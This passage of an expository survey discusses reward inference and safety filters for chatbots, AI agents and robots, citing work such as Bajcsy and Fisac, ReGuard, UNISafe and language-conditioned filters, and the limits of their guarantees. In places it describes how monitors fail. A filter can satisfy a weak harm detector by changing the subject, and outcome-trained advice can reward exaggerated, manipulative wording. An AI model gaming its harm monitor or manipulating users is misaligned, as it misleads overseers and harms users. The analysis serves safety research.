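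Using a roughly correct planner instead is risky. Skalse and Abate argue that no realistic model of human behaviour will be free of error, so it matters how much small errors affect the inferred reward. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work which found that, in tasks with continuous actions, an arbitrarily small error in the model of behaviour can cause an almost arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward.

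Schwarzer and colleagues train a network to predict a person's reward directly from their behaviour, without modelling the planner. The training examples pair behaviour, which may include bad attempts or gestures, with the reward the person was pursuing. They prove that with enough data, under standard assumptions, no other method does better on average, provided that behaviour in use comes from the same distribution as the training examples. Like exchangeability, this condition fails if people start to behave differently around the robot. Because the guarantee covers only average performance, it does not limit how wrong the network can be about a particular owner.

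The known rewards in the training data supply the normative assumption, because someone had to state what each person wanted. The querying method also relies on people's statements, because the user's answers determine which features are locked. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's judgements of their own values change with the order of the questions. A robot could therefore get permission to throw out the newspapers one day and not another, and its proof would hold in both cases.

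## Safety filters for conversational AI and AI agents

A chatbot can contribute to an accident without controlling any machine. Suppose a child asks one how to make popcorn, and it says to put the kernels in a bowl and microwave them. The answer is accurate, but if the child picks a metal bowl, the microwave may catch fire. In *Human-AI Safety*, Bajcsy and Fisac use a similar example to argue that conversations need safety filters too. The chatbot's reply corresponds to the steering command, and the child's next action is the disturbance. A filter should change the reply to "use a microwave-safe bowl" before the child picks a bowl.

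They distinguish a person's needs from their values to separate harm from mere disappointment. Values go into the objective that the AI tries to maximise. Needs are hard constraints, and safety means never violating them. A violation may leave the person injured, financially ruined, socially ostracised or psychologically harmed.

### A worst-case game with a chatbot user

A full description of the game would include the state of the world and the person's beliefs and intentions, which the AI can't observe. Bajcsy and Fisac therefore run the game on the AI's internal state z. For a chatbot, z can be the list of numbers into which its language model encodes the conversation so far. After each exchange it changes according to

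z(t+1) = f(z(t), a(t), h(t), o(t))

where a is the AI's output, h is what the person does, and o is anything else the AI observes. The person's action may be a reply, a thumbs-down or an online purchase. With z in place of positions and speeds, the Isaacs equation defines a safety value function as before.

The action bound depends on z, and at its widest it contains every possible action. A designer can narrow it to exclude reckless behaviour, such as doing something harmful while aware of the danger.

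The microwave example shows why some narrowing is necessary. A child could put a metal bowl in the microwave even after a warning. If the bound allows this, no reply is safe, not even a refusal, because the child may go ahead alone. The proof therefore has to assume that people heed warnings. In the radar data, only about a third of the airline pilots climbed as instructed, which suggests that a designer should test this assumption.

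The failure set also changes, because the AI can't always observe whether it has harmed someone. The filter uses an inferred failure set, which contains the internal states in which the AI assesses that harm may have occurred. Bajcsy and Fisac list four sources for this set: rules fixed by developers or society, common sense extracted from a language model, explicit statements from the user (about an allergy, for example), and needs inferred from the user's behaviour. As anecdotal evidence that a language model can supply common sense, they gave GPT-4 a conversation about popcorn in which nobody mentioned metal. It answered that the user might have come to harm because the bowl might not have been microwave-safe.

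### What the theorem guarantees

Their theorem carries over the result that Hsu and colleagues proved for filters in general. It says that the AI's internal state never enters the inferred failure set, whatever the AI's ordinary policy proposes, under these conditions:

- At the start, the monitor judges that the fallback policy can keep the system safe.
- The monitor's judgements about the fallback policy are accurate.
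- Everything the person does lies within the action bound.

The accuracy condition is stricter than it looks because the equation Bajcsy and Fisac give for the value function averages over what the AI might observe next. Suppose an action leads to a state of value 1 with probability 0.9 and a state of value −1 otherwise. The average is 0.8, so a monitor based on it approves the action, even though there is a 0.1 probability of reaching a state from which the AI cannot rule out failure. To support a claim about every step, the monitor has to use the worst possible observation instead of the average.

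Even when all the conditions hold, the theorem concerns only the AI's own assessment. Real safety also requires that

real harm to the person ⇒ z is in the inferred failure set

If a chatbot's model doesn't link metal with fire, the chatbot can satisfy the theorem even when a user starts a fire by microwaving metal. Psychological harm is even harder to detect. Bajcsy and Fisac give the example of a chatbot that makes a subtly racist remark and doesn't detect its effect on the user.

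Training a filter against a poor harm detector can make matters worse. If the detector reacts only when users say they are distressed, changing the subject keeps z out of the inferred failure set as effectively as helping does. Similarly, the forklift controller met its specification by stopping forever at its station.

Bajcsy and Fisac concede that, because generative AI is learned and approximate, such systems will probably have only statistical assurances for the foreseeable future. These assurances leave room for rare but catastrophic events, and even rare events happen often when a chatbot has many users. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023. If each had one conversation a week, and each conversation had a one-in-a-million chance of causing serious harm, about 100 people would be seriously harmed every week.

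### Judging text or judging consequences

Most filters for language models, usually called guardrails, check the text itself. *BarrierSteer* (2026) trains a classifier on the language model's internal activity, using questions and answers labelled safe or unsafe. A control barrier function then steers the text away from the unsafe side of the classifier's boundary as the model writes. *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (2026) also requires a minimum distance from the boundary. Its analysis covers only the region where the safety score is smooth enough and the filter's input still affects the score. Both methods depend on a score for the text, and the popcorn answer would probably score well.

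Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2026), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, trained a filter on the consequences of actions instead. They also object that guardrails usually respond to danger by refusing to act, which doesn't help when a car is heading for an obstacle. Their filter, ReGuard, is a small language model fine-tuned by trial and error in a simulator. Like the racing filter, it learns one function, Q(z, a), which gives the safety value of taking action a in state z. The simulator measures failure in the world, for example by the distance to an obstacle or the amount left in a budget.

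This function supplies both the monitor and the fallback policy. If Q is positive for the agent's proposed action, the filter allows the action. Otherwise ReGuard writes a replacement. It chooses each piece of text by adding a multiple of Q to the base model's scores, so that the result is both fluent and safe. ReGuard needs only the agent's inputs and outputs, not its parameters.

Training uses a discounted version of the value equation, because standard learning algorithms need it to converge:

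Q = (1 − γ) · margin + γ · min(margin, best Q at the next step)

where the margin is the distance to failure just after the action, and γ lies between 0 and 1. Discounting can make a doomed state look safe. With γ = 0.9, a margin of 1 and a best next value of −0.1, Q is 0.1 − 0.09 = 0.01. This is positive, although failure is already unavoidable. The robot filters described below use the same kind of equation, usually with a small safety threshold above zero.

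### ReGuard's results

In the first test, a language model steered a simulated car between obstacles, using only a written description of the scene. When the fallback policies drove the car the whole way, the results were:

| Policy | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the car's true position | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Trained on a language model's verdicts on single actions | 44.4% | 55.6% |
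| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

Training on single actions can work if the labels are correct. It reached 81.9 percent with labels from the policy that had the true position. The GPT results are weak evidence about newer models, or about models with more time to reason.

ReGuard's monitor was less impressive than its driving. It flagged only 56 percent of the proposed actions from which ReGuard's fallback then failed to recover. Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that the monitor overestimates the fallback policy, so the theorem's accuracy condition did not hold.

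They then used ReGuard as a filter for three other language models of different sizes, and it gave the highest success rate with each. A monitor modelled on LlamaGuard, a widely used text classifier, had fewer failures, but only because it ended the simulation whenever it detected danger. Adding a fallback policy to that monitor hardly improved its success rate. It had learned to predict whether the next action would cause a crash, so it often raised the alarm after a crash had become unavoidable.

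In the second test, a shopping agent could remove at most five items from a basket before checkout and had to keep the total under $50. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight baskets, as did GPT-4o, while unassisted small models managed four or five. In one case, a small model cut a basket from $469.89 to $118.98, whereas ReGuard cut it to $40.94. With eight baskets, these differences are only suggestive.

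The third test comes closest to a conversation. ReGuard advised a driver, played by another language model, who then decided how to steer. One version of the driver had no particular character, and the other followed advice only if it sounded urgent.

| Driver | Failures alone | Failures with ReGuard | Success alone | Success with ReGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No set character | 54.7% | 25.4% | 44.9% | 64.2% |
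| Needs urgency | 67.8% | 57.1% | 26.4% | 41.6% |

Pandya and colleagues told ReGuard the correct steering direction in advance, so the test measured whether it could word advice that the driver would follow. It told the driver who needed urgent wording to steer "RIGHT immediately". Urgent wording is useful near an obstacle, but training on outcomes rewards any wording that works, including exaggeration. Bajcsy and Fisac warn that others could misuse their framework to manipulate users.

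No people took part in these tests, and the driver was a single fixed program. The results therefore apply to people only to the extent that they respond to advice as that program does. ReGuard's value function does not assume worst-case human behaviour. Pandya and colleagues also note that the method needs a simulator that gives reliable outcomes, which many tasks for AI agents still lack.

### Modelling dependence on a chatbot

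Picano and Niyato (2026), in *Shielded Trajectory Sampling for Personalized Relational Safety in Conversational AI*, do plan against several possible users, and the harm they address is psychological. They divide a user's relationship with a chatbot into five stages:

- The user treats it as a tool.
- The user attributes thoughts and feelings to it.
- The user adapts their behaviour to its apparent social role.
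- The user's emotional attachment extends into daily life.
- The chatbot displaces human relationships.

The system can't observe the user's stage, so it estimates the probability of each stage from cues in the user's messages. Before each reply, it chooses a strategy, such as encouraging companionship or maintaining boundaries. Each candidate model of the user gives the probability that a strategy moves the user to another stage. The system may use a strategy only if some plan for the coming turns starts with that strategy and avoids the harmful stages with probability at least 1 − δ under every candidate model.

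Suppose the risk limit δ is 5 percent, and a plan that begins with a warm reply carries a 2 percent risk under one model of the user and an 8 percent risk under another. The system rejects the plan because the second risk exceeds the limit, even if the first model is more likely. This treats uncertainty about the user much as a worst-case game does, but the guarantee still depends on the real user resembling one of the candidate models. The check also looks only a fixed number of turns ahead and starts afresh at every turn, so a small permitted risk can accumulate over a long relationship.

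To check plans quickly, Picano and Niyato assume that one strategy is the most protective at every stage and under every model. This may not hold for real users, since firm boundaries could help one lonely person and drive another further from help. In simulations where protective replies had only a limited effect, the planner led to less harm than a filter that had memory but did not plan ahead, and was similarly useful. The researchers also tested cue extraction on real messages. Their learned planner closely matched exact calculations, which shows that it solves the model well, but not that people move between the stages as the model predicts.

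### Filters that run on a learned world model

Robotics researchers have faced a similar problem with harms such as spills, which are easy to see but hard to write as equations. They use a world model, a neural network that compresses camera images into an internal state and predicts how each action will change it. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) trained a classifier to recognise failures in that internal state, then learned the safety value function from futures simulated by the world model. Engineers call the result a latent safety filter.

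In a simulated task where a robot had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over, the filter reduced failures from 36 to 20 percent of runs. On a real robot that had learned to lift an open bag of sweets by the wrong end, the filter cut the number of runs with a spill by 63.6 percent, but sweets still spilled in about a quarter of runs. It also overrode a human operator who tried to pull the bag up sharply. Nakamura and colleagues say that even a perfectly computed value function would give an assurance only relative to the training data, because the robot avoids failure in its own representation of the world.

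That representation can make unsafe states look safe. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a world model trained without data from inside a forbidden region. When the simulated car entered the region, the model's next predicted image showed the car somewhere safe. The paper's filter, UNISafe, therefore treats unfamiliar situations as failures. It counts a situation as unfamiliar when several networks' predictions of the next state disagree by more than a threshold.

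In 1,000 simulated attempts to pull a block from a stack, the robot failed in 41 percent without a filter, 30 percent with an ordinary latent filter and 20 percent with UNISafe. The share of attempts that it neither completed nor failed rose from 1 to 8 percent. Conformal prediction sets the alarm threshold, but it guarantees only that familiar situations will rarely trigger the alarm. It doesn't guarantee that the filter will catch any particular share of unfamiliar ones, and Seo and colleagues state that they can't guarantee zero failures.

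Networks trained on the same data can also make the same wrong prediction. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) drove a simulated car onto a slippery patch where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The networks in UNISafe still made similar predictions, and the car crashed. In a more complicated robot-arm task, UNISafe had the fewest failures when conditions changed, but it classed so many situations as unfamiliar that the arm often stalled.

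Cao and Bansal instead compare each prediction with what the cameras record a moment later. When the errors grow, their filter considers a wider range of states around the next prediction and uses the lowest safety value among them. This kept the car from hitting the obstacle. In tests on a real robot arm with delayed camera images, the filter rescued twice as many failing runs as the best of the other filters. The method reacts only after an error has appeared, and Cao and Bansal say it gives no formal safety guarantee.

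A chatbot could compare a user's reply with the one it predicted, but much of what matters about a user never appears in the text. If the world model wrongly predicts that a remark won't hurt a user's confidence, the user's next message may still look as expected, in which case the filter has no error to react to.

### Telling a filter in words what to avoid

The filters above each enforce one fixed safety rule, whereas a chatbot or household robot would have to respect the needs of many users. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) trained a single filter that takes its rule as a sentence, such as "avoid the milk box" (*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*). In a simulated grasping task using camera images, the filter reduced collisions with the named objects from 76 to 46 percent of runs, but successful deliveries fell from 100 to 40 percent. In a wiping task, collisions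 fell only from 84 to 72 percent, and the share of dirt removed fell from 62 to 6 percent.

To test whether the filter followed the sentence or just avoided everything, the researchers sent the robot towards either the forbidden object or a permitted one. In the grasping task, the robot touched the forbidden object in 26 percent of runs and the permitted one in 74 percent. With objects that weren't in the training data, the figures were 52 and 60 percent, so the filter barely distinguished between them. In *CrossSafe*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) trained one filter on four two-armed robots, and it also reduced collisions on a fifth. A filter can therefore carry over to a new robot, but this doesn't test whether it can apply a new rule.

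The language-conditioned study also tested whether existing AI models could supply the failure set, as Bajcsy and Fisac had hoped. Eleven models judged from images whether a robot had disturbed an object it was supposed to avoid. Half of the 500 images showed a failure. The most accurate model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognised 56 percent of the failures and 95 percent of the safe scenes. GPT-5.5 recognised 53 percent of the failures, and several smaller models recognised almost none. One model recognised 86 percent but also classified most of the safe scenes as failures. The test was difficult because a slight displacement may not be visible in a single image. Still, a filter that relied on the most accurate model would have missed nearly half of the failures, and its safety theorem would not have covered the ones it missed.

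### Whether guarantees can cover conversations

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) sets out a general programme for giving advanced AI systems quantitative safety guarantees. It requires a world model, a safety specification and a verifier that establishes that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model. The world model should include all future effects of the system relevant to the specification and, where feasible, should overestimate the range of possible outcomes.

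The main objection to using safety filters on systems that talk to people is that nobody has a trustworthy model of how people respond psychologically. Physics limits how far a pedestrian can run in 1.5 seconds, even when their goals are unknown, but no comparable law limits how much a sentence can change someone's mood or beliefs. If a designer assumes a wider range of responses as a precaution, almost any sentence might devastate some possible user and silence might harm a user in crisis, so the safe set is empty. If the designer narrows the range using recorded conversations, the guarantee has the same weakness as a conformal margin, because the chatbot may make people behave differently from those in the recordings.

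Using language models to simulate users doesn't remove this difficulty, because predicting most users accurately does not bound what the remaining few will do. Bajcsy and Fisac do expect safety assurances to grow stronger as AI models become more capable, and better models should predict people more accurately. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of language models in control systems, also notes that these models lack formal guarantees that classical control methods have.

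*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* offers a partial reply. Its world model need not be complete, because the detail required depends on the specification and on where the system operates. A guarantee may also be an upper bound on the probability of a violation, and it may rest on several world models instead of one. The calculation by Picano and Niyato has this form. Using several models makes the guarantee less dependent on any one of them, but the guarantee still fails for a user whom none of them describes.

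The point about detail is the stronger one, because many specifications for AI agents don't involve psychology. Suppose a shopping agent must never spend more than $50 without permission. Every payment passes through a program that adds up the total and blocks any payment that would exceed the limit. The proof doesn't require a model of the shopper or of the language model. It requires only that the program is correct and that the agent has no other way to pay. The filter can block the harmful action itself, just as a filter in a car can block a driver's steering command.

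A chatbot's filter can block text, but it can't control what users do after reading the text it lets through. It could guarantee that every recipe involving a microwave includes a warning about metal. To guarantee that no child who reads such a recipe starts a fire by microwaving metal, the designer would also have to assume that children follow the warning.
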